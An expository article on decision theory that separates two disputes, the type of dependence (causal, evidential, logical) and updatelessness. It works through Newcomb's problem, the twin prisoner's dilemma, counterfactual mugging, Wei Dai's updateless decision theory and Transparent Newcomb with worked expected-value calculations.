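# Type of dependence and updatelessness: two separate disagreements among decision theories

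## Which two questions divide decision theories?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and desires. Rival decision theories agree about most everyday choices but disagree about some unusual cases that philosophers have debated since the late 1960s. In most of these cases, someone has predicted the choice in advance, or someone else is reasoning exactly as the agent does. Two questions divide the theories. The first is whether an outcome must be caused by a choice to count in evaluating it, or whether it is enough that the choice is a sign of the outcome or that both follow from the same reasoning. The second is whether the agent should judge a choice using everything it now knows or using the beliefs it had before it observed anything. A theorist can answer either question without answering the other.

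### Expected utility and the word "if"

The theories share some machinery. A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The examples below treat dollars as utilities, so that $2,000 is exactly twice as good as $1,000, which is false of most people but keeps the arithmetic simple. The expected utility of an act is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it is if the agent performs the act:

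EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The probabilities that weight the outcomes have to vary with the act. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying. Her mistake is to treat whether she passes as already settled. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Suppose also that studying and passing is worth 1 to her, studying and failing −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

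Nobody in the debate disputes that. What they dispute is the "if" in the formula.

One reading is conditioning, which means adding "I did this" to one's beliefs and seeing what else becomes likely. P(outcome | act) is the probability of the outcome and the act together, divided by the probability of the act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses these probabilities in the expected utility formula, so an evidential agent picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had performed.

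Another reading is intervening, in which the agent imagines changing the act directly while everything the act does not cause stays as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this precise using a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. An intervention sets the act to the chosen value, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes only what lies downstream. Pearl writes this as do(act), and causal decision theory (CDT) uses P(outcome | do(act)). Older versions of CDT need no graphs and lead to the same choices in the problems below.

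*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference between conditional and counterfactual dependence with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Anyone who picked up the $1 probably had a reason, such as a strange man nearby paying $1,000 apiece for $1 bills. So, conditional on taking the $1, she may well be rich. But if she had taken the $1 with nothing else about the world different, she would be $99 poorer.

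### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and left. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

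| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who conditions reasons that one-boxing would be very good news about the opaque box:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT agents take one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the first figure as $999,000, but later get $990,000 from the same odds.) With these sums, conditioning favours one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

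An agent who intervenes gets a different answer. The forecast has already been made, so intervening on her act doesn't change what is in the opaque box. Her credence p that the box is full is therefore the same whichever act she considers. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for any p, so CDT agents take both boxes.

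The causal agent can see that she is going to take both boxes and that the predictor very probably foresaw this, so her p should be about 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000 to her, as it is to the evidential agent. They disagree about what one-boxing would have been worth. The causal agent thinks $10,000, and the evidential agent thinks $990,000.

Schwarz gives a good argument for the causal side. A friend who helped fill the boxes and knows what is in them would advise you to take both, whether the opaque box is empty or full. You know this without asking her, so you may as well take both. One-boxers reply that they nearly always leave with a million, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Schwarz's two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody concludes that buying a business-class ticket makes people rich. On this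 view, the one-boxers were lucky to face a full box and gave up $1,000 by not taking both.

How much evidential agents' greater winnings prove depends partly on how far the theory an agent follows affects the forecast. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) works out this dependence. With the sums above, evidential agents do better on average only if being an evidential agent rather than a causal one lowers the chance of a two-boxing forecast by more than one in a thousand ($1,000/$1,000,000). A predictor that studies how the agent reasons will easily meet this condition, but one that goes by the agent's age and home town might not. If the agent's theory makes no difference to the forecast, two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead. Schwarz reports no consensus after more than 50 years of argument.

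### Exact copies

A third reading of "if" appears when a second copy of the agent replaces the predictor. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are exact copies in separate rooms with no way to communicate. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same sums as in Newcomb's problem. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The table above also applies here, with "twin cooperates" in place of "box full" and "twin defects" in place of "box empty". The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

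The causal agent defects because nothing she does in her room can affect the other room. Her copy reasons the same way, so they each leave with $1,000. The evidential agent cooperates because cooperating is conclusive evidence that her copy does the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the cooperative result for a different reason. A decision function is a rule that takes in an agent's beliefs, aims and observations and outputs an act. The two copies run the same function, much as two pocket calculators both run addition. Both calculators will show 7336 if you enter 6288 + 1048 into each. If you imagine the sum coming out differently, you should imagine both screens changing, even if the calculators are on opposite sides of the world and exchange no signals. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. A plainer name is logical dependence, meaning that the outcome varies with what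 the agent's decision function outputs, wherever something computes that function.

The third operation is to intervene on the function's output. The agent imagines that the function outputs "cooperate" and changes everything that depends on that output, including her copy's act. She gets $1,000,000 in this case and $1,000 if the function outputs "defect", so she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent takes the place of the copy, and the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under conditioning.

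A version of the twin case in MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, shows where causal and logical dependence differ. You and your twin are programs compiled from identical source code on separate machines. Supposing that your program had turned out differently could mean that the compiled program changed only on your machine, in which case your twin's program stays the same. It could also mean that the source code compiles differently everywhere, in which case your twin's program changes too. The first reading uses the ordinary physical notion of causation, on which the shared source code is a common cause of two separate programs. The second treats the result of compiling the source code as a single abstract object that both machines reflect.

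Logical dependence is also narrower than evidential dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pink calculator in Paris and, by coincidence, another pink one in Tokyo. Their colours match, but if the Paris owner had bought a green one, the Tokyo one would still be pink. Similarly, if a gene gives people both a taste for smoking and a tendency to get cancer, smoking may be evidence of the gene, but the gene does not logically depend on the decision to smoke, because it does not compute that decision.

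The notion gets harder to apply in cases between coincidence and exact copying. Schwarz describes an ordinary prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner, a person much like her, will choose as she does. If both confess they get 5 years each, if both stay silent they get 1 year each, and if only one confesses she goes free while the other gets 8. Conditional on confessing, she expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 years, and conditional on staying silent, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, so the evidential agent stays silent. It is unclear whether these two people run "the same function", and there is no agreed measure of how alike two reasoners must be.

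Schwarz raises a deeper difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an edited version of a referee's report on the paper. If the agent's function in fact outputs "defect", then the supposition that it outputs "cooperate" is a mathematical falsehood, like 6288 + 1048 = 7337. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so on that supposition the twin would both cooperate and defect. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for such suppositions. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible, and in their own calculations they assume a graph of what depends on what. MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent could in principle learn causal probabilities from a randomised trial, whereas no one has described an experiment that would reveal logical ones. The twin case still works as an illustration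 because the right graph is obvious for exact copies, but the right graph is less clear for agents who are only somewhat alike.

### Before or after looking

The second question is which stage of the agent's learning the probabilities in the formula should come from. In an updateful theory, a choice is judged from the posterior standpoint, using beliefs updated on everything the agent has observed. In an updateless theory, it is judged from the prior standpoint, using the beliefs the agent held before making the observations in the problem. Both standard theories, EDT and CDT, are updateful.

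From the prior standpoint, the agent doesn't yet know what she will see, so she evaluates policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation she might make. If a forecast may announce rain or sun, and she can take an umbrella or leave it, she has four policies, including "umbrella if rain, none if sun" and "umbrella regardless". An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility from the prior standpoint and performs the act it assigns to the forecast she hears. She still uses the forecast, because the best policy makes her act depend on it.

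With umbrellas, the updateful agent does the same thing, because the weather does not depend on what anyone would do on hearing a forecast. The two standpoints can lead to different choices when someone else acts on what the agent *would* do. Suppose a lender lends only to people she expects to repay, and nobody can force a selfish borrower to repay. Once the borrower has the money, repaying is just a loss. Before the lender has decided, however, a policy of repaying looks good because it gets the borrower the loan.

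In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, evidential agents choose the same way whether or not they update, because they see nothing before choosing that tells them what the box contains. With nothing relevant to observe, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. An EDT agent who updates on all her evidence takes one box and expects $990,000, and she would do no better by being updateless. The same is true of evidential agents in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The case of a causal agent is less simple, because a policy fixed before the forecast might cause the forecast.

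### How the questions came to be bundled

The two questions are often treated together, largely because of the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. It introduces functional decision theory (FDT), which differs from CDT in two ways. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, whereas a CDT agent intervenes on the physical act. An FDT agent also does not condition on what she observes; she uses the observation only to determine which of the function's outputs to intervene on. The paper compares FDT with EDT and CDT, which have neither feature, so when FDT agents end up richer than both, a reader cannot tell from the comparison alone which of the two changes is responsible.

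The problem is visible in the paper's main results. FDT agents beat CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, but so do updateful evidential agents. FDT agents beat EDT agents in the smoking case, but so do updateful causal agents. FDT agents beat both CDT and EDT agents in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a dying hitchhiker only if she expects him to pay her once he is safe. In this case, they win because they don't update on already being safe.

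Even people close to the paper have read it differently. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI published *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and two philosophers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of the philosophers, Joe Carlsmith, had been "rounding FDT off to 'updateless CDT'". Abram Demski of MIRI held that FDT might or might not be updateless. Bensinger thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had meant FDT to be updateless and to leave open whether the agent conditions or intervenes, but that their paper, written to win over mainstream philosophers, "brushed a lot of the interesting details under the rug".

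Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, proposed three separate distinctions: whether an agent thinks of itself as an algorithm or a physical object, whether it reasons evidentially or causally, and whether it updates. He thought FDT was mostly about the first. MacDermott and colleagues later merged the first two, arguing that an agent's decision is already evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations. That leaves the type of dependence and whether the agent updates, and they describe FDT as combining logical dependence with updatelessness.

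## What does it mean to decide from the prior?

To isolate the effect of updating, we need a problem in which the agent learns something before she chooses and someone else acts on what she would do after learning it. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, a predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She first hears about the arrangement after the toss, when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

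Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so she can't be paying to get a better deal next time. (If the game repeated, even an ordinary causal agent might pay, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* points out, because paying now could help her win $10,000 in a later round.) She had no warning, so she couldn't have signed a contract penalising her for refusing. For readers who believe that every quantum outcome happens in some branch of the universe, Nesov adds that the coin lands tails in nearly all the branches, so she isn't paying on behalf of other versions of herself who saw heads.

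One of Nesov's readers proposed an everyday version of Omega's offer. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out when the seller calls, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would say you owe Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Other readers pointed out two differences from Omega's offer. You have a continuing friendship with Bob to protect, and Bob might have given you the winnings even if you were not the kind of person who would pay him back.

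### The same sums from two standpoints

An agent who updates knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is worth −$100 to her and refusing is worth $0.

She refuses to pay whichever type of dependence she cares about. If she is an evidential agent, paying is excellent evidence that Omega would have predicted payment. If she is a logical agent, the output of her decision function determines what Omega would have predicted. But that prediction earns her money only on heads, and her probability for heads is now zero. A causal agent also refuses, whether or not her choice could have caused the prediction.

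From the prior standpoint, the agent compares two policies:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy she has. Paying has an expected value of $5,000q − $50 and refusing has an expected value of $5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 50.5%. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50.

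These sums assume that a different policy would go with a different prediction by Omega. The type of dependence determines what this requires. A logical agent needs Omega to work out what her decision function returns on tails, while an evidential agent needs only to regard her policy as evidence about the prediction. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls the link between policy and prediction a questionable assumption that usually comes with the set-up.

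A causal agent chooses to pay only if she settles her policy before Omega can no longer be influenced by it, not just before she learns how the coin fell. Suppose Omega predicts her by scanning her brain and running the copy. If she settles her policy before the scan, it physically affects the copy, and she chooses to pay. If she settles it after the scan but before she learns how the coin fell, she can no longer affect the copy. Let p be her credence that Omega has already predicted payment. A policy of paying is then worth $5,000p − $50 and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000p, so she refuses.

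| Dependence that counts | Pay, after tails | Refuse, after tails | Policy of paying, from the prior | Policy of refusing, from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | −$100 | $0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| Logical | −$100 | $0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| Causal, policy settled before the scan | −$100 | $0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| Causal, policy settled after the scan | −$100 | $0 | $5,000p − $50 | $5,000p |

So all three kinds of agent refuse to pay when they decide from the posterior and pay when they decide from the prior, provided that the causal agent's prior dates from before the scan. Their refusal also depends on the agent being sure that she is not the copy Omega is running.

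The reference page on LessWrong describes the clash between the two standpoints as dynamic inconsistency. Given an early chance to commit, an agent strictly prefers a different choice from the one she would make in the moment. For example, someone sets an early alarm at night but keeps hitting snooze in the morning, because their preferences shift as the reward of sleep gets closer. Nesov's agent differs in that she wants money just as much after the toss as before it, and only her beliefs have changed.

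An agent decides from the prior when she does a calculation now, using the probabilities she would have had without the observation, and then acts on the result. She need not have thought about the problem earlier, and in Nesov's story she had no chance to. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes such choices as a kind of cooperation with one's past self. The picture is helpful, but the past self may never have asked for that cooperation.

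### Choosing a policy and not conditioning

Deciding from the prior changes the usual procedure in two ways that people often treat as one. The agent evaluates policies instead of acts, and she stops conditioning on what she has observed.

Suppose she now chooses between policies but still uses her updated beliefs. She has learned that the coin landed tails, so she gives heads probability zero. "Pay if asked" is then worth −$100 and "refuse if asked" is worth $0, so she refuses, as she did when choosing between acts.

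This case answered a question in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Joe Carlsmith asked for an example that separates an agent who updates but evaluates policies from an agent who is updateless, and Abram Demski replied, "Counterfactual mugging!" Demski thought that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, described agents of the first kind. TDT agents think of themselves as controlling their whole policy, and every instance of themselves, but they still update on what they see, and they refuse to pay Omega. According to an older version of the LessWrong page, a TDT agent does what she would have committed to given everything she has observed so far, while an updateless agent does what she would have committed to before observing any of it.

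In MacDermott and colleagues' notation, an updateful evidential agent maximises E[U | act, observation], the expected utility given the act and the observation. An updateful causal agent maximises E[U | do(act), observation]. The updateless versions, E[U | rule] and E[U | do(rule)], drop the observation and replace the act with the rule, which is the agent's policy. They argue that an agent has to make both changes to act as she would ideally have committed to act.

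Nesov's problem, which they don't discuss, shows why dropping the observation is not enough for either standard theory. Suppose a causal agent ignores the news about the coin but still intervenes on her physical act. The act comes after the prediction and can't alter it, so she calculates that paying has a 50% chance of losing her $100 and no benefit. An evidential agent who drops the observation but then conditions on the act also fails to count the $10,000. Omega asks for money only on tails, and she pays only when asked, so conditioning on paying tells her again that the coin landed tails. To include the $10,000 in their calculations, both agents have to evaluate the policy of paying if asked, which also makes a difference on heads.

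MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which evaluating policies rather than individual actions changes what an agent chooses if she conditions on her observations. They suggest that it may be most natural to think of every decision theory as evaluating policies, with some theories conditioning on the observation and some not. They therefore prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

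Their claim needs one qualification, for causal agents. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a causal agent has no evidence to condition on. By their own reckoning, she takes both boxes if she intervenes on her act and one box if she intervenes on her policy, because her policy causally affects the predictor's forecast. So the switch to policies can matter by itself. It doesn't matter in counterfactual mugging, where she is certain the coin landed tails and so gains nothing from a better forecast.

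### Wei Dai's proposal

Nesov published his problem in March 2009. That August, the computer scientist Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which proposed what is now called updateless decision theory (UDT). The post doesn't use that name, according to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai wrote it partly because Yudkowsky had not yet published TDT, and tried to combine ideas that LessWrong users had been discussing into a theory less prone to paradox.

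Dai asks the reader to imagine being S, the decision algorithm of an AI. S receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. The reader then considers what would follow if S returned one output on X rather than another. Any program that calls S with input X would receive that output, and so would any program that instead uses different code that always gives the same results as S. These consequences are logical, and Dai extends them to the physical world by treating the universe as another program that runs S somewhere inside it.

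The AI doesn't know which program its universe is, so its designer gives S a list of candidate programs, a probability for each, and a utility function over the ways they might run. When X arrives, S considers each possible output, works out how the programs on the list would run if it returned that output, and returns the one with the highest expected utility.

The probabilities attached to the list of programs never change. A Bayesian would use X to rule out the programs in which the AI never sees X, then rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Dai's scheme doesn't need this step. If a program never calls S with input X and doesn't otherwise depend on S's output for X, it runs the same whatever that output is. It therefore adds the same amount to every option's score, so S can leave it out of the comparison.

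Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, written as a short program. (Dai has Omega ask for the money on heads. The sides are swapped here to match Nesov's version.) The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". If it lands heads, the program calls Omega's prediction routine, which forecasts what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "give $100". With a perfect forecast:

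- S gives $100 on "tails": the AI ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050
- S refuses on "tails": the AI ends with $100 either way, an average of $100

The difference is $4,950, as before. The heads case never calls S with the input "tails", so a Bayesian who saw tails would rule that case out. S keeps it because the forecast in the heads case depends on what S returns on "tails". S has to examine the prediction routine to work out how strong this dependence is. Giving up the $100 costs $50 on average, and a forecast of payment is worth $5,000 on average, so S should pay if doing so raises the probability of that forecast by more than one percentage point.

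*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) argues more briefly that the decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, that the two have equal weight, and that learning which one you are in doesn't change the sum.

Dai left two large problems open. The first is how an algorithm should form beliefs about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out, such as what a complicated program would do. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies these beliefs. The second is how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

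As first written, S optimised only its output for the input it had received. Dai revised this in 2010 so that S chooses a whole policy, and the revised version goes by the name UDT1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set both versions out formally. In the later one, the algorithm scores every policy f that it might be carrying out:

EU(f) = sum over histories E of M(f, E) × U(E)

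A history E is one way that all the programs on the list might run, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm carries out f, and U(E) is its utility. The formula doesn't include the input, so the algorithm finds the best policy, f\*, before it considers what it has seen. When the input X arrives, it returns f\*(X), the output that f\* assigns to X. If it remembers f\*, it never needs to calculate another expected utility.

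Dai's proposal had forerunners in philosophy. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the idea of choosing a policy to David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They also mention a similar decision procedure that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits both Dai and Nesov with inventing UDT.

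### What an updateless agent does with its observations

An updateless agent still uses what she observes, although the word "updateless" suggests otherwise. In McAllister's formula, she ignores X while choosing the policy, then relies entirely on X to find out what the policy tells her to do. One of Nesov's readers took "updateless" to mean that the agent ignores what she sees, and objected that a policy set now and never updated could not be sensible. Another reader replied that an updateless agent can still do different things in different circumstances.

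Dai's second example shows that this can reproduce ordinary learning. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them out one at a time, and before each draw S has to state the probability that the next ball is red. S scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so it maximises its average score by stating the true probability, which is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. That gives 5/10 for the first ball, 4/9 for the second if the first was red, and 3/8 for the third if the first two were red. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same answers. S gives them without updating. It never rules out any sequence of draws, but its answer to "one red ball so far" affects its score only in the sequences that begin with a red ball.

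The general reason is easiest to see by splitting up the value of a policy according to what the agent might observe:

EU(policy) = sum over observations o of P(o) × E[U | o, policy]

Usually, what happens to her after observing o depends on what her policy prescribes for o, and not on what it prescribes for observations she didn't make. Each term then contains only one of the policy's instructions, so she can find the best policy by maximising each term separately. Multiplying a term by P(o) doesn't change which act makes it largest, so the best instruction for o is the act that an updating agent would choose after seeing o (setting aside the causal agent's special difficulty in Newcomb's problem). In Nesov's problem she can't maximise the terms separately, because both depend on whether she would pay on tails. If she would, the tails term is 0.5 × (−$100) and the heads term is 0.5 × $10,000.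 An agent who has updated on tails considers only the tails term, in which paying loses her money.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent who chooses policies can always act as if she were conditioning on her observations, since "do whatever a Bayesian would do" is one of the available policies, but an agent who conditions can't always act as if she had chosen a policy. They conclude that policy choosers do better whenever the two differ. This is true on average, measured from the prior, but among agents who have seen tails, those who refuse to pay are $100 richer.

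In their own example, an agent uses an observation in the updateless way. A researcher who can perfectly predict a wealthy AI trader has written a computer virus. If released, it will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the trader sends the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if sure that the trader will pay. A causal agent who finds that the virus is out pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless trader reasons that the best policy is to refuse on seeing the virus, and it relies on its observation of the virus to know that the policy now tells it to refuse. Because the researcher predicts perfectly and won't release the virus against a trader with this policy, the trader makes that observation only in the researcher's forecast.

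In some problems the best policy prescribes the same act whatever the agent sees. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, with a payoff that rewards honesty, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws Low and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, so an Alice who updates shows it. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she always shows Low cards, he will take a hidden card to be High. She then loses $1 whenever she draws High, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. The updateless Alice therefore hides a Low card, losing 25 cents she could have avoided, because the same policy saves her 75 cents when she draws High. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual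 mugging, although Bob needs no special powers of prediction. Alice knows which card she holds, but she hides it either way because that is the best policy.

In another case from the discussion of Nesov's post, a box contains either Omega, who plays Nesov's game, or "No-mega", who makes no request and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If r is the prior probability that the box holds No-mega, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − r) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth r × $10,000, so paying is better if r is less than about 33%. An updateless agent doesn't revise r when it sees who is in the box.

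Suppose the agent opens the box and Omega comes out, announces tails and asks for $100. If she is updateless, her answer still depends on r, even though she can see that No-mega wasn't inside, because No-mega would have paid her according to how she treats Omega. At r = 10% she pays, since paying has an expected value of $4,455 and refusing has one of $1,000. At r = 50% she refuses, since refusing has an expected value of $5,000 and paying has one of $2,475. She uses what she sees to decide which instruction to carry out, but she doesn't update the probabilities she used to choose that instruction.

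This requires a prior that covers every situation the agent might meet. *Embedded Agency* points out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee them all, and that a realistic agent, being smaller than the world it lives in, sometimes has to think of possibilities its earlier self never considered. Demski raised a related difficulty in the exchange with Carlsmith, asking "which prior?" and how much of what an agent knows it should set aside. The difficulty is easy to miss in Nesov's coin example because everyone agrees on what the agent should have believed about a fair coin before the toss.

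## Why does Transparent Newcomb turn on updatelessness?

In counterfactual mugging, the agent sees how a coin landed, and nothing about her affects the coin. In Transparent Newcomb, she sees the result of a prediction about her own choice. The set-up is the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that both boxes are transparent, so she can see $1,000 in the small box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the large one. If she sees the million, should she take both boxes or only the large one?

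Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, described an early version, which Greene (2018) quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories*. The subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Gibbard and Harper were responding to the argument that evidential agents win more in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, retells the case with two transparent boxes and a nearly infallible predictor. Causal and evidential agents both take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000. Agents who take only the large box, whatever they see in it, usually leave with a million. So if winning less counts against causal agents in the ordinary problem, it also counts against evidential agents in this one.

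Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) gives a more exact rule for the predictor, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt. The predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. As before, it is right 99% of the time.

### What seeing the money changes

MacDermott and colleagues draw the problem as a graph with separate nodes for the agent's decision rule (her policy) and her act. An arrow runs from the rule to the act, and another path runs from the rule to the prediction, because a good predictor bases its prediction on what sort of agent she is. The act and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff.

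In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an evidential agent takes one box only because her act is evidence about the rule that produced it. That rule is evidence about the prediction, which determines whether she gets the million.

Making the boxes transparent adds an arrow from the prediction to the act, since she now sees what the predictor did before she chooses. An agent who updates must then condition on the prediction, and conditioning on something in the middle of a chain stops evidence from passing along it. A neighbour's umbrella is evidence of rain until you see the rain yourself. Likewise, taking one box was good news about the large box only while she didn't know what was in it. Once she sees the million, one box is worth $1,000,000 to her and both are worth $1,001,000. According to Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, if she learned that she had taken both, she would conclude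 that the predictor had made a mistake, not that she had misread the contents.

A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see the money, because intervening on her act breaks its correlation with the prediction. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box in the original problem but takes both when the box is transparent, so the two agents no longer disagree.

An updateless agent doesn't condition on the prediction, and she evaluates rules instead of acts. The route from her rule through the prediction to the payoff therefore stays open. MacDermott and colleagues find that the updateless versions of evidential, causal and functional decision theory all lead to one box here, and the updateful versions all lead to both. (For the causal version, the prediction has to come late enough for the agent's rule to cause it.)

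Arbital describes an exception, an updating agent who takes only one box. She follows TDT, whose agents refuse to pay Omega. She accepts that the large box is full, then asks what would have happened if her algorithm had returned "take both". She recalculates everything that depends on the algorithm, including the contents of the box in front of her, and concludes that the box would have been empty. The updateful functional agent in MacDermott and colleagues' scheme instead takes both boxes, because she holds what she has seen fixed when she supposes a different choice.

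The two procedures give different results only when the observation depends on the agent's algorithm. The coin in Nesov's counterfactual mugging doesn't depend on it, so a TDT agent who recalculates still concludes that the coin landed tails. This makes counterfactual mugging a cleaner test of whether an agent updates than Transparent Newcomb, which separates updating agents from updateless ones only if the updating agents treat what they have seen as settled.

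Some evidence suggests that ordinary one-boxers rely on the prior standpoint more than on evidential dependence. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class were evidentialists. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there, and after some discussion many of the one-boxers agreed that this reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent. This is a single class, but the students' reason was already about policies in the original problem, where the opaque box made that harder to see.

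### Four policies

Once the agent can see into the large box, she has four policies instead of two, as *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. With Drescher's rule and a 99% predictor, their values from the prior standpoint are:

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
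| One box | One box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

(MacDermott and colleagues also give $990,010 and $11,000, but their printed calculation of the second figure uses $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000, which gives $10,990.) The best policy is to leave the $1,000 only when the million is there. If the box is empty, she has no reason to leave the $1,000, because her choice in that case doesn't affect whether the predictor fills the box.

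Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result by varying only what the agent's function returns when she sees a full box. Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if the large one is empty. Returning "one box" is then worth $990,000 + $10q and returning "both" is worth $10,010 + $990q, so "one box" is better by at least $979,010 for any q. She calculates this while looking at the million, but when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the large box would probably be empty.

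Suppose 1,000 agents follow the best policy and another 1,000 always take both boxes. On average, 990 of the first group find the million and leave the $1,000 behind, while the other ten find the large box empty. In the second group, an average of 990 get $1,000, and the other ten find the million, take both boxes, and get $1,001,000, more than anyone else.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that if you can see the million, taking both boxes guarantees you $1,000 more, so a causal agent in that position does better than a functional one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that 99 out of 100 agents who would take both never get into that position. Both sides have their arithmetic right, and Greene traces the disagreement to what each would vary in an experiment. If we vary the act and hold fixed whatever it doesn't cause, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we vary the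 decision theory that people follow and let the predictor respond to it, the people who leave the $1,000 end up far richer.

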